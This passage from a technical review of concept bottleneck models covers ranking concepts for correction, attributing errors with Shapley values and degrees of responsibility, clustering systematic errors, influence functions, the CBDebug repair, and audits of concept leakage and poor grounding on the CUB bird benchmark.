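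This depends on the detector being somewhat uncertain. Suppose it had scored the striped chest at 0.02 instead of 0.2. The chest's ECTP would fall to 0.018, while that of plain sides would be 0.044, so a user would check the sides first, even though correcting the chest, not the sides, would repair the answer. If the detector assigns probability 1 to a wrong value, the concept's ECTP is zero.

ECTP also measures change in any direction, so it doesn't guarantee a shift of probability towards the correct class, as Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning to Receive Help*. They train a model to imitate a rule called Skyline, which picks the concept whose true value would give the true class the highest probability. Skyline needs the true concepts and the true label, which are available in training, but the trained model can suggest concepts to check without them.

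For k concepts, expected change in target prediction (ECTP) requires 2k + 2 runs of the label predictor, or 226 for the 112 concepts in the bird dataset CUB. This computation is usually a small burden compared with an expert's time. On SkinCon, a dataset of expert-annotated skin images, Shin and colleagues found that ECTP reduced errors faster than the other practical rules they tested, although about 29% of the predicted labels were still wrong after all the concepts had been corrected. On CUB, even the simple rule of checking the most uncertain concepts first halved the error after 12 corrections, compared with 43 in random order. When they corrected related bird attributes together, ranking by contribution did no better than random order.

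Other rules use similar quantities. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, combine the detector's uncertainty about a concept, the concept's expected effect on the predicted class and the cost of asking. Cost matters in their chest X-ray task because a layperson can recognise some concepts, such as a fracture, while others require a radiologist. They first recalibrate the detector's probabilities to reduce overconfidence. For their Sudoku task, Skirzyński and colleagues score each concept by q(1 − q), where q is its predicted probability, times the change in the label probability between the concept's two possible values, divided by the cost of checking it. They recalculate the scores after every check because each new value can change the importance of the remaining concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also tests a rule that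 picks the concept expected to most reduce uncertainty about the label.

These rules suggest which concepts to check before anyone has found a mistake. A high score doesn't mean the concept is wrong. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) averages ECTP over many misclassified images to look for repeated errors, but for a single image, someone still has to check the concept.

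### Searching for a small set of corrections

When no single concept correction fixes the answer, a user may want the shortest list of corrections that does. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025) build such a list greedily in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, adding the most promising correction at each step.

Their method needs the true label but not the true concepts. It assumes that each concept has the value the true class favours. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, this is 1 if the true class gives the concept a positive weight and 0 otherwise. Each concept's gain is

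gain = |∂f/∂cᵢ| × |assumed value − ĉᵢ|.

The first factor is how sensitive the true class's score is to the concept. In logistic regression, this is the size of the concept's weight. The method sets the concept with the largest gain to its assumed value, reruns the label predictor, and continues down the list until the model predicts the true class. On three image datasets, this took fewer changes than ranking the concepts by weight alone, which can waste steps changing scores that are already close to the desired value.

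The method can include useless changes, although Zhang and colleagues call its result the minimal set. Their label predictor gives each class a prototype, a list of 0s and 1s marking which concepts the class should have, and predicts the class whose prototype is nearest to the concept scores. Suppose the prototypes of both the true and the wrong species include black wings, and the detector scores black wings at 0.1. The gain is 0.9, so this concept may well come first. But raising the score to 1 shortens the distance to both prototypes by 0.9, so the margin doesn't change.

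Ranking by dᵢ(ĉᵢ − cᵢ) avoids this problem if the true values are known. For a linear predictor and two classes, correcting concepts in that order gives the smallest set of corrections that fixes the error. With more classes or a nonlinear predictor, the only sure method may be to try every combination. For 112 concepts, there are 6,216 pairs and 227,920 sets of three.

The assumed values are a more serious problem for error attribution. If the model correctly identifies a crow but someone has labelled the image "raven", the search will still return a list of "corrections" that changes the answer to raven, even if every concept score was right. Zhang and colleagues say the list can serve as a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have to be different for the model to give another answer. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual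 Counterfactual Explanations*, produce such explanations for ordinary networks. When they trained models on data with a misleading correlation, their method identified it from a single misclassified image.

### Shapley values for nonlinear predictors

In a nonlinear label predictor, the effect of one concept can depend on another, so the concepts no longer have fixed weights for dividing the margin among them. Shapley values, which come from the theory of sharing costs among several people, are one way to divide it.

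Suppose a predictor counts plain sides towards the wrong species only when it has also missed the stripes on the chest. The margins are:

| Scores the detector got wrong | Margin |
|---|---|
| Neither | −1.5 |
| Only plain sides | −1.5 |
| Only striped chest | 0.5 |
| Both | 2.5 |

The two errors together raise the margin by 4. Starting from the true values, introducing the chest error first adds 2, and the sides error then adds another 2. In the opposite order, the sides error adds nothing, and the chest error then adds 4. The Shapley value is each error's average contribution over the two orders, which is 3 for the chest and 1 for the sides. Correcting only the chest would instead lower the margin by 4, and correcting only the sides would lower it by 2. These drops add up to 6 because both include the 2 that the errors add only when they occur together.

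For n concepts, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

S runs over every set of concepts that leaves out i. Here, v(S) is the margin when the concepts in S have their predicted scores and all the others have their true values. The Shapley values always add up to M − M*, and for a linear predictor, concept i's value is dᵢ(ĉᵢ − cᵢ).

Measuring from the true values is a choice that matters, because Sundararajan and Najmi show that different versions of the Shapley value give very different results even though they use the same formula. One common version replaces missing values with averages over similar training examples. In their diabetes task, a linear model did not use seven of its ten variables, but this version still assigned those seven some credit. With concepts, it could attribute an error to "black back" only because black backs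 often occur with black wings.

Methods can give different results even with the same starting point. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the function is (x₁ + x₂)³, and x₁ rises from 0 to 5 while x₂ rises from 0 to 1. Shapley values assign 170 of the total change of 216 to x₁ and 46 to x₂. Integrated gradients, which adds up small changes as both inputs rise together, assigns 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂.

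Another limitation is that an exact calculation for 112 concepts can require about 5 × 10³³ combinations. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 reduces this number, because a concept that then matches its true value gets no blame and can be left out. With four wrong concepts, only 16 combinations remain, but rounding can change the margin being investigated. Some combinations may also be impossible, such as a wing that is both wholly black and wholly white, and the label predictor may produce odd outputs for them.

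### When more than one concept is to blame

Even an exact division doesn't always trace an error to a single concept. If a linear predictor would have a margin of −1.5 with the true concepts, and the detector gets two concepts wrong in ways that each raise the margin by the same amount, both concepts receive equal shares of the error.

| Effect of each error | Margin with both errors | After correcting one | After correcting both |
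|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| +2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The formula assigns half the error to each concept in both cases. In the first case, the answer is wrong only because both concepts are wrong, so correcting either one fixes it. In the second, either error is enough to make the answer wrong, so a user has to correct both. Someone who tested the correction of each concept on its own would therefore blame both concepts in the first case and neither in the second.

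Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* proposes a measure that distinguishes these cases. A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that factor decisive. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, any one of the winner's supporters could have changed the result, so each has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five supporters would have to switch sides before another vote became decisive, so each has responsibility 1/6. Similarly, each concept error has responsibility 1 in the first row of the table and 1/2 in the second.

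A concept's degree of responsibility can differ sharply from its share of the margin. In the bird example, plain sides account for 1.2 of the 3.55 points, but their degree of responsibility is zero if the only permitted changes are corrections to true values. No combination of those corrections makes plain sides decisive, because the missed stripes alone keep the answer wrong and correcting them is enough to make it right.

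*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves a general relation between what keeps an answer in place and what changes it. Applied to concept errors, this means every repair must correct at least one error from each set that is sufficient to cause the wrong answer. In the first row, the two errors are sufficient only together, so correcting either one fixes the answer. In the second, each error is sufficient on its own, so a repair must correct both.

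There can be several equally small repairs. If correcting each of three errors would add 1 to a margin of −1.5, correcting any two would fix the answer, and a greedy search would return whichever pair it reached first. A successful repair may also include unnecessary corrections. *TRACE* (2026) describes a model that assesses brain tumours from scans. The model classified one patient as having responded completely to treatment, although the tumour was growing. Correcting two tumour volumes changed the answer to progressive disease, but one would have to try each correction alone to find out whether both were necessary.

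### What was mistaken and what changes the answer

Changing a correct concept score can also fix a wrong answer. In the bird example, correcting plain sides leaves a margin of 0.85. Setting white throat to 0 then lowers the margin to −0.05, and the model gives the right answer. But the bird does have a white throat, so this change replaces a nearly correct score with a false one. A search that only checks whether the answer changes can't distinguish this change from a correction.

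*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model that labeled a picture of a barber chair "barbershop". The image's concept scores are the same for both classes, so the researchers traced the error to how strongly each class responds to the concepts. "Barbershop" responds more strongly than "barber chair" to the concept "a customer". Giving both classes the same response to that concept corrected five predictions in a sample of 100 and introduced two new errors. The picture may well include a customer, in which case the concept score was right and the model gave it too much influence.

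A correct concept value can also lead to a wrong answer. Most photographs of black terns in CUB show black underparts, but some show white ones. Shin and colleagues found that a model trained on majority values tended to identify these unusual birds correctly only if it wrongly predicted black underparts. Correcting that prediction can therefore make the model misidentify the bird.

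## How are repeated errors traced and repaired?

Correcting the predicted size of one bird doesn't stop the model from misjudging the next one. If many errors have the same cause, it is more useful to find them all, work out what they share, and change the model or its training data.

### Grouping errors by their concepts

The CB-SLICE method of Konforti and colleagues takes a model's errors on validation images, which are not used in training, and clusters those with similar concept mistakes.

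The method first selects the concepts that matter most to the errors. For each class, it averages each concept's ECTP, the estimate of how much checking a concept would change the answer, over the misclassified images that belong to that class. The ten concepts with the highest averages from each class make up the error-prone set.

The method then clusters the misclassified images by their scores (logits) for these concepts. It uses a Gaussian mixture, which models each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud around a centre and gives every image a probability of belonging to each cluster. Two images can have similar scores even if the scores are right for only one of them. CB-SLICE therefore trains the clusters so that an image's membership also predicts both its true concept values and the values the model gave it. Small birds that the model scored as medium-sized should then be clustered together,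 separately from birds that really are medium-sized.

To name a cluster, CB-SLICE repeats the ECTP calculation, but measures each concept's effect on the probability that an image belongs to the cluster instead of its effect on the predicted answer. The five concepts with the largest effect become the cluster's keywords, each marked as present or absent. Comparing these keywords with the annotations shows whether the model got those concepts right.

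The last step ranks the clusters, so that a user can start with the most informative:

score = ρ · ½ · [A + (1 + B)/2]

A is 1 if the model gives every member the same wrong answer and 0 if the wrong answers are spread evenly over all classes. B is the average cosine similarity between the members' logits and the cluster's centre, so it is high for a compact cluster. The factor ρ = 1 − exp(−N/τ) lowers the score of small clusters, where N is the cluster's size and τ sets how strong the penalty is. In a task with two classes, A measures whether the members belong to the same true class, since each class has only one possible wrong answer.

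### How well the clusters match known weaknesses

Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets with built-in biases. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and only 184 of its 3,682 training landbirds are on water. In CelebA, a set of face photographs, the task is to predict a person's sex from 39 other attributes. In MetaShift, the cats are mostly indoors and the dogs mostly outdoors. In MNIST-Sum, the model adds two handwritten digits from 0 to 3. The pair 1 and 1 is red in 90% of cases, and the pair 2 and 2 is a tenth as common as other pairs.

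For each group that the bias should make difficult, the researchers found the best-matching cluster. They measured what share of the cluster's ten most typical members belonged to the group, and what share of all its members did. The table gives averages for sequentially trained models, alongside the best result from five other methods.

| Dataset | Difficult groups | Ten most typical: CB-SLICE | Best other | All members: CB-SLICE | Best other |
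|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water, waterbirds on land | 78% | 72% (Domino) | 70% | 25% (HiBug2) |
| CelebA | Blond men, women with heavy makeup | 92% | 63% (Domino) | 66% | 51% (HiBug2) |
| MetaShift | Outdoor cats, indoor dogs | 82% | 83% (GEORGE) | 76% | 69% (GEORGE) |
| MNIST-Sum | 1 and 1 not in red, 2 and 2 | 95% | 50% (HiBug2) | 90% | 56% (HiBug2) |

The other two methods, Spotlight and k-means clustering, did much worse. But CB-SLICE had the advantage of clustering only misclassified images, which Konforti and colleagues think probably explains its lead. On Waterbirds, the two difficult groups make up 5% of the validation images but about 44% of the model's errors, as calculated from the reported accuracies. Running every method on only the misclassified images would show more clearly how much the concepts help.

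The keywords can be more specific than the known bias. One Waterbirds cluster contains landbirds that the model classified as waterbirds after wrongly scoring them as medium-sized. About 94% of the birds annotated as medium-sized are waterbirds, so this mistake pushes the model strongly towards the wrong answer. The water background can't fully explain these errors, since the model classifies about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. In MNIST-Sum, the method found a group of errors that nobody had deliberately introduced, in which the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6.

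### Clusters where every keyword is right

Some systematic errors in Konforti and colleagues' results occurred even though the concept predictions were correct. This contradicts the claim they use to motivate their method, that "systematic errors must originate from these concept predictions". The MNIST-Sum models got every validation image of 2 and 2 wrong, and every image of 1 and 1 that was not red. The keywords in the clusters for these groups were correct. For example, the model recognised both 2s but output 5. The two groups account for 50 of the sequential model's roughly 136 errors.

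The fault is in the label predictor's weights. A linear layer can add two digits a and b by giving each possible sum s a score of s(a + b) − s²/2, which is highest for the correct sum. For 2 and 2, the answer 4 scores 8, while 3 and 5 each score 7.5. But only 25 of the 3,775 training images showed this pair, and the model did not learn weights that handle it. Retraining the label predictor on the true concepts of the same images might well fail too, because the pair would still be rare. Adding more images of the pair would be a better repair.

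CB-SLICE can still find such groups because ECTP picks concepts that affect the answer, even if the model got them right, so a keyword does not necessarily indicate a mistake.

Missing concepts are harder to diagnose. In the robot task, an incomplete concept list left out pointy feet. A cluster of misclassified robots with unfamiliar feet could have correct values for every listed concept, as the pairs of 2s did, although the cause of the error is different. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete or noisy concepts may weaken the method. Their benchmarks do little to test this, because the attribute behind each planted correlation, such as a lake background or the colour red, is on the concept list.

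### From a concept to its training data

When a detector keeps scoring small birds as medium-sized, the cause may be a set of mislabelled training images. One could look for them by leaving out each image in turn and retraining, but that would take thousands of training runs. An influence function estimates the effect from the trained model instead:

I = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

The loss L measures how wrong the model is on one example, and its gradient ∇L shows how the loss would change with each of the model's parameters. H is a matrix describing the curvature of the total training loss, which determines how far the parameters move when one example gets more weight. The value I is an estimate of how much the test loss would rise if the training example got slightly more weight. A positive value means the example made this prediction worse.

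*CLIF* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to bottleneck models that predict star ratings from restaurant reviews. It reports the values with the opposite sign, so harmful examples are negative. For a test review complaining of salty pasta and overcooked steak, the most influential training review complained of salty risotto and dry chicken.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave 100 randomly chosen training reviews an obviously wrong label, then set the weight of those reviews to zero. With the language model Llama 3.2 3B on the CEBaB dataset, accuracy fell from 84.35% to 82.27% after the mislabeling and returned to 84.32% after the reweighting. Four other language models showed the same pattern. Because the researchers already knew which reviews they had corrupted, the experiment shows that discounting known bad examples repairs the damage, but not that influence functions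 can find them. Testing that would require checking how many of the 100 appear among the examples that influence functions rank as most harmful.

CLIF also gives each concept vⱼ an influence score for an input z:

I(vⱼ) = (∂t̂/∂vⱼ) · ∇L(z)ᵀ Q⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here t̂ is the model's output and Q plays the same role as H. Everything after the first factor is the same for all of an input's concepts, so the ranking depends only on how strongly the output responds to each concept. With CLIF's linear label predictor, this response is the concept's weight. The formula can identify an influential concept but doesn't connect it to particular training examples.

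One can estimate which training examples made the score for a single concept, such as "medium-sized", worse by replacing the test loss in the original formula with the loss on that concept. Similarly, for language models, *Concept Influence* (2026) replaces the test loss with the activation of a vector that represents a trait, such as sycophancy, to look for the training data that strengthened that trait.

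Influence functions can also help repair these errors. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* uses them to estimate, without retraining from scratch, how the model would change if its developers removed certain concept annotations, whole concepts or training examples. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a similar approach. Both methods are approximate, and Sun and colleagues note that influence estimates can be unstable for deep networks, whose loss has a complicated shape.

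### Why deleting a concept may not be enough

Some errors occur because the model uses a concept it shouldn't, such as "lake" in a bird classifier, even if it detects that concept perfectly. Enouen and Galhotra describe two ways that the obvious repair, setting the weights of "lake" to zero, can fail.

After a concept is deleted, other concepts may still carry some of the same information. Suppose the score for "hooked seabird beak" rises by 0.4 whenever there is water in the picture, and the concept has a weight of 2 for waterbirds. After someone deletes "lake", a water background still adds 0.8 points to the waterbird score through the beak concept. A model that relied heavily on backgrounds may also have learned little else, so deleting the background concepts leaves it with too few useful ones.

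Retraining on the same data can also bring the problem back. In one model, ordinary retraining replaced the deleted background concepts with new ones, including "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds.

Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, changes the training data before retraining. It first records how strongly each training image activates the rejected concepts. Then it makes a copy of these records with the class labels shuffled, which breaks any link between class and background, and trains a classifier to tell shuffled records from real ones. If the classifier gives an image's record a probability η of being shuffled, the image gets the weight

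u = η / (1 − η).

A waterbird on a beach is typical of the real data, so η might be 0.2 and the weight 0.25. A waterbird on grass looks more like a shuffled record, so η might be 0.8 and the weight 4. These weights make the model learn more from birds whose background doesn't match their class. CBDebug also mixes pictures of rejected concepts into many of the low-weight images while keeping their labels, for example by adding bamboo to a photograph of a waterbird on water.

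Six computer science graduate students chose which concepts to reject in two kinds of model. PIP-Net uses image patches as concepts, and Post-hoc CBM uses text concepts. The table shows accuracy on the group where each model did worst, such as waterbirds on land.

| Repair | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
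| Delete concepts | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Delete and retrain normally | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| CBDebug, weighting only | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| Full CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Deletion helped PIP-Net slightly and hurt Post-hoc CBM badly. Enouen and Galhotra suggest this is because Post-hoc CBM uses only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net, so it has fewer others to rely on. CBDebug improved all four models, but the gains varied a lot. The 51.9% for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds has a standard deviation of 16 points across the six sessions.

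The researchers retrained only the final linear layer of Post-hoc CBM. The concept scores stayed the same, so any trace of water in the beak score remained, and the repair could only reduce the weight given to that score. After CBDebug, the top five concepts for waterbirds no longer included any backgrounds, but they did include orange wings, orange eyes and an orange nape, which are not typical of waterbirds in general.

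The repair also depends on people agreeing about what to remove. On the two datasets, pairs of users agreed on 97.9% and 82.4% of PIP-Net's concepts, but only 51.4% and 44.8% of Post-hoc CBM's. Each user could only keep or reject a concept for the whole task, so the method can't handle a concept that is useful for one class and misleading for another.

Improving a model's accuracy on its worst group can lower its average accuracy. When a language model chose the concepts to remove from a CelebA classifier of hair colour, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

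### Equally accurate models can blame different concepts

Retraining may produce a model that is just as accurate but uses other concepts. The set of all models that perform about equally well on a task is its Rashomon set. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as every pair of concept detector g and label predictor f with

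L(f, g) ≤ L(reference model) + ε,

where L adds the error rates for labels and concepts on validation data. They set ε to 0.03, which allows a loss of about 1.5 percentage points in each.

Ten models shared one frozen image network and were trained together. Each had its own concept detectors, label predictor and small set of adjustments to the network. The training rewarded accuracy and penalised models for giving the same image similar concept scores.

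The researchers then listed each model's ten most important concepts and counted how many different concepts appeared across the lists. If all ten models had relied on the same ten concepts, the count would have been 10. It was 59 on AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs, and 63 on CUB. For models that differed only in their random starting values, the counts were still 43 and 51, respectively.

For example, the models recognised a beaver for very different reasons. One relied mainly on what beavers lack, including stripes and the ability to fly. Another gave weight to chewing teeth and small size. In a third, the absence of hands contributed by far the most. All the concept predictions behind these explanations were correct, so the models differed in which facts they used.

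This matters for error attribution because a concept's share of an error is dᵢ(ĉᵢ − cᵢ), and the weight difference dᵢ depends on the model. In the earlier bird example, the striped chest's share was 2.4 and the plain sides' share was 1.2. Another model with the same concept scores but weight differences of −1 and 4, instead of −3 and 2, would give the chest 0.8 and the sides 2.4. Both calculations are exact, but the chest contributes more to the error in the first model and the sides contribute more in the second. The concept scores may also differ between models, as they do among those that Feng and colleagues trained.

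An attribution therefore describes one model and doesn't establish which attribute makes the bird hard to classify. If the error is traced to the same concept in several equally accurate models, that is better evidence of a problem in the data or the task, although models trained on the same data can share a bias.

Having several models also lets a user switch models instead of retraining one. One of the models relied heavily on "jungle" to recognise deer, and a user who objects to that could choose another that relies on it less. Feng and colleagues warn that a developer could cherry-pick the model with the most convincing explanations. They suggest fixing the selection criteria in advance or reporting the whole set of models alongside the chosen one.

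## Do concept scores mean what their names say?

The formula for a concept's share of an error gives the same result whatever the concept is called. Suppose a model misclassifies a bird with a curved beak. The score for "curved beak" is 0.3, the true value is 1 and the weight difference is −3, so the concept's share of the error is exactly −3 × (0.3 − 1) = 2.1. But if the detector identifies curved beaks by the head markings of the species that have them, the score may be low because the head is in shadow. Collecting more photographs of curved beaks would then do little to fix the error.

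The score in this example is poorly grounded, meaning that it depends on evidence a person wouldn't look at to judge the concept. An exact attribution can also mislead because of leakage, where the label predictor uses information that the concepts don't express. That information may be in the exact values of the scores or come by another route, such as the vectors of a concept embedding model.

Misrepresented concepts and leakage can occur separately. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a detector trained on data unlike the task's, whose scores misrepresent the concepts although measured leakage is zero. In another case it describes, the detector is fitted to the task's own data, but the label predictor still uses leaked information.

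### A score that carries the class

Ravens and crows both have black wings, so the true value of "black wings" can't distinguish them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector gives typical ravens a score of 0.9 and typical crows 0.7, perhaps because ravens are glossier. The label predictor computes 10 × score − 8 and outputs "raven" if the result is positive.

| Bird | True value | Score | Result | Answer | Answer with the score set to 1 |
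|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical raven | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | raven | raven |
| Typical crow | 1 | 0.7 | −1 | crow | raven |
| Dull raven | 1 | 0.75 | −0.5 | crow | raven |

Every score rounds to the true value, so the detector's concept accuracy is perfect. The model also classifies typical birds correctly, using a concept that is identical for both species. When it mistakes the dull raven for a crow, the formula assigns the whole error to "black wings", and setting that score to 1 corrects the answer. But the detector had recognised the black wings and missed the gloss, which isn't on the concept list. Setting the score to 1 for the typical crow, which is also its true value, makes the model classify that bird as a raven. Feeding the model its own rounded concept scores, the control described earlier, would reveal the problem.

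Training the detector without the labels doesn't prevent this. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a detector for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were false for every image, so they couldn't help tell odd digits from even ones. A second network given only the detector's probabilities still told them apart with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The probability for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it also carries some information about the kind of image.

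A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another of their tasks, the label depended on three independent concepts, but the bottleneck had only two. A network given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875, where AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. The jointly trained bottleneck model reached 0.999, and each of its two scores partly predicted the missing third concept. The learned label predictors also made one concept look more important than it was in the true rule, which matters because error attribution relies on the learned weights.

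Rounding the scores removes much of the leakage, though *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad hoc remedy. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) found that hard scores leak less than soft ones, but that models that use them are often less accurate and more difficult to train.

### Two leakage scores

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information. I(a, b) is the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and the entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about y to begin with. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares what the predicted score and the true value each reveal about the label:

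CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ, y)/H(y))

With equal numbers of typical ravens and crows, the score for "black wings" is enough to identify the species, even though the true value gives no information about it, so CTL is 1, its maximum.

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

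A model's overall scores are averages over its concepts and over its pairs of concepts. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead defines leakage over all the concepts together, as I(y; ĉ | c), the information the soft scores add about the label once the hard values are known.

Ordinary accuracy can miss leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple 3D objects, and both had 100% accuracy on concepts and labels. After the researchers corrected every concept, one model's label accuracy stayed at 100%, while the other's fell to about 33%. The second model also had clearly higher leakage scores (CTL and ICL).

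To test the leakage scores more widely, they trained soft-score and logit models with different weights on the concept loss. For each model, they corrected every concept and measured how far its accuracy fell below that of a label predictor trained on the true concepts. The table shows how strongly this shortfall correlates with each leakage score, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The last column is for an older measure, which uses extra networks trained to predict each concept from the other concepts' scores.

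| Task | CTL | ICL | Older measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial table, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Artificial table, strongly related concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Flat shapes, unrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Flat shapes, related concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3D objects, unrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3D objects, related concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
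| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL's correlation was statistically significant in all eight settings and ICL's in five. Measured by the squared correlation, CTL accounts for about half of the variation on CUB and a quarter on skin lesions. A high CTL is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't closely predict how a particular model will respond to corrections.

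The experiments also identified several causes of leakage: too little weight on the concept loss, logits or vectors for yes-or-no concepts, and missing concepts. Another cause was using a linear label predictor when the task's true rule isn't linear, which increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons. A linear predictor makes it possible to divide an error exactly among the concepts, but choosing one for that reason may make the concept scores less trustworthy.

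A concept embedding model can respond well to corrections even if it leaks. Training with random interventions can cause the model to put more information about the label into whichever of a concept's two vectors matches the truth. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage, and found it on CUB and on the artificial table. If a user corrects "black wings" and the answer becomes right, the label information hidden in the chosen vector may be the reason.

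CTL and ICL can both be low because a model's prediction doesn't depend on its concept scores. When Skirzyński and colleagues compared four architectures, the energy-based model scored 0.002 on CTL and 0 on ICL, against 0.052 and 0.012 for the standard model. But the energy-based model predicts the label from the image. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes another test that could catch this. The test retrains a model on concept labels shuffled among the images and counts any accuracy above chance as leakage.

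CTL also can't detect poor grounding. Suppose a detector computes its "curved beak" score entirely from head markings, and gives exactly 1 to every species labelled as having a curved beak and 0 to the others. The score always equals the true value, so CTL is zero and rounding the score doesn't change it.

### What the labels in CUB can support

An October 2026 audit by Saralajew and colleagues found that the standard bird benchmark encourages this kind of shortcut. The benchmark's species-wide labels agree with crowdworkers' annotations of individual photographs 82% of the time. Keeping only the annotations that the crowdworkers were certain about raises this to just 84%, so hesitant annotators aren't the main cause of the mismatch. Some disagreements arise because a photograph hides a leg or tail that the species label describes. In nearly two-thirds of disagreements, the annotator saw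 something that the species label marks as absent. For example, labels set by majority vote can omit the plumage of the less photographed sex.

A detector that reported only what each photograph shows would therefore match the species labels about 82% of the time. The bottleneck models in the audit matched them about 95% of the time, which suggests that the models predict what is typical of a species whether or not it is visible. Annotation mistakes may explain some of the difference, since a single non-expert annotated each photograph and the majority vote behind the species labels corrects some of those mistakes.

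The audit's other reference point is 37.5%, the accuracy of the best classifier given only the per-photograph annotations. If concept scores contained only information about the annotated concepts, a classifier using them should reach roughly the same accuracy. To test this, the researchers froze trained models and fitted linear probes to predict the species from the models' concept scores.

| Model | Training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
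|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | Species-wide | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding | Species-wide | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | Per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding | Per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

The concept embedding model trained on per-photograph labels was 15 points more accurate than its concept scores could explain. A probe on its internal vectors reached 68.6%, so the vectors contained the information missing from the scores. Tracing this model's errors through its displayed scores would therefore cover only part of what determined its answers.

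With species-wide labels, rounding the scores lowered performance by less than one point, because rounding preserves each species' unique combination of concept values. A model can therefore pass a rounding test without using the parts that its concepts name.

### How class information enters the scores

Saralajew and colleagues then varied how much of the image each feature could draw on. They trained detectors only on concepts, with a separate set of features for each concept, and measured how accurately a probe could predict the species from the resulting scores. The ordinary network, ResNet50, can use most or all of the image for each feature. The others, BagNets, compute each feature from a small square patch of a 224-pixel-wide image.

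| Area available to each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Restricting features to 33-pixel patches lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about five. Most of the class information beyond the reference level therefore seems to come from the wider image. The researchers caution that replacing the network may change more than its field of view, and small patches also make real shapes and patterns harder to recognise. The match between 43% and the 37.5% reference is also loose, since the same design trained on per-photograph labels reached only 25%.

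Training on the species label restored some of the information. When the 33-pixel model learned concepts and labels jointly, the probe's accuracy at identifying birds rose from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

A concept score can also depend on the strength of the image's features. A standard concept score is the product of three numbers: the length of the image's feature vector, the length of the concept's weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between them. Only the cosine measures how well the image matches the concept. In a standard model, the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores, and images with long feature vectors tended to activate many concepts at once. Fixing both lengths reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%.

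### Heads that stand in for wings

With patch-based features, one can find the exact patch that produced a concept's score. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether this patch lay within about 34 pixels of the body part the concept describes. They included only visible parts and concepts the model had correctly marked as present.

| Part named by the concept | Near the part, species-wide labels | Near the part, per-photograph labels |
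|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

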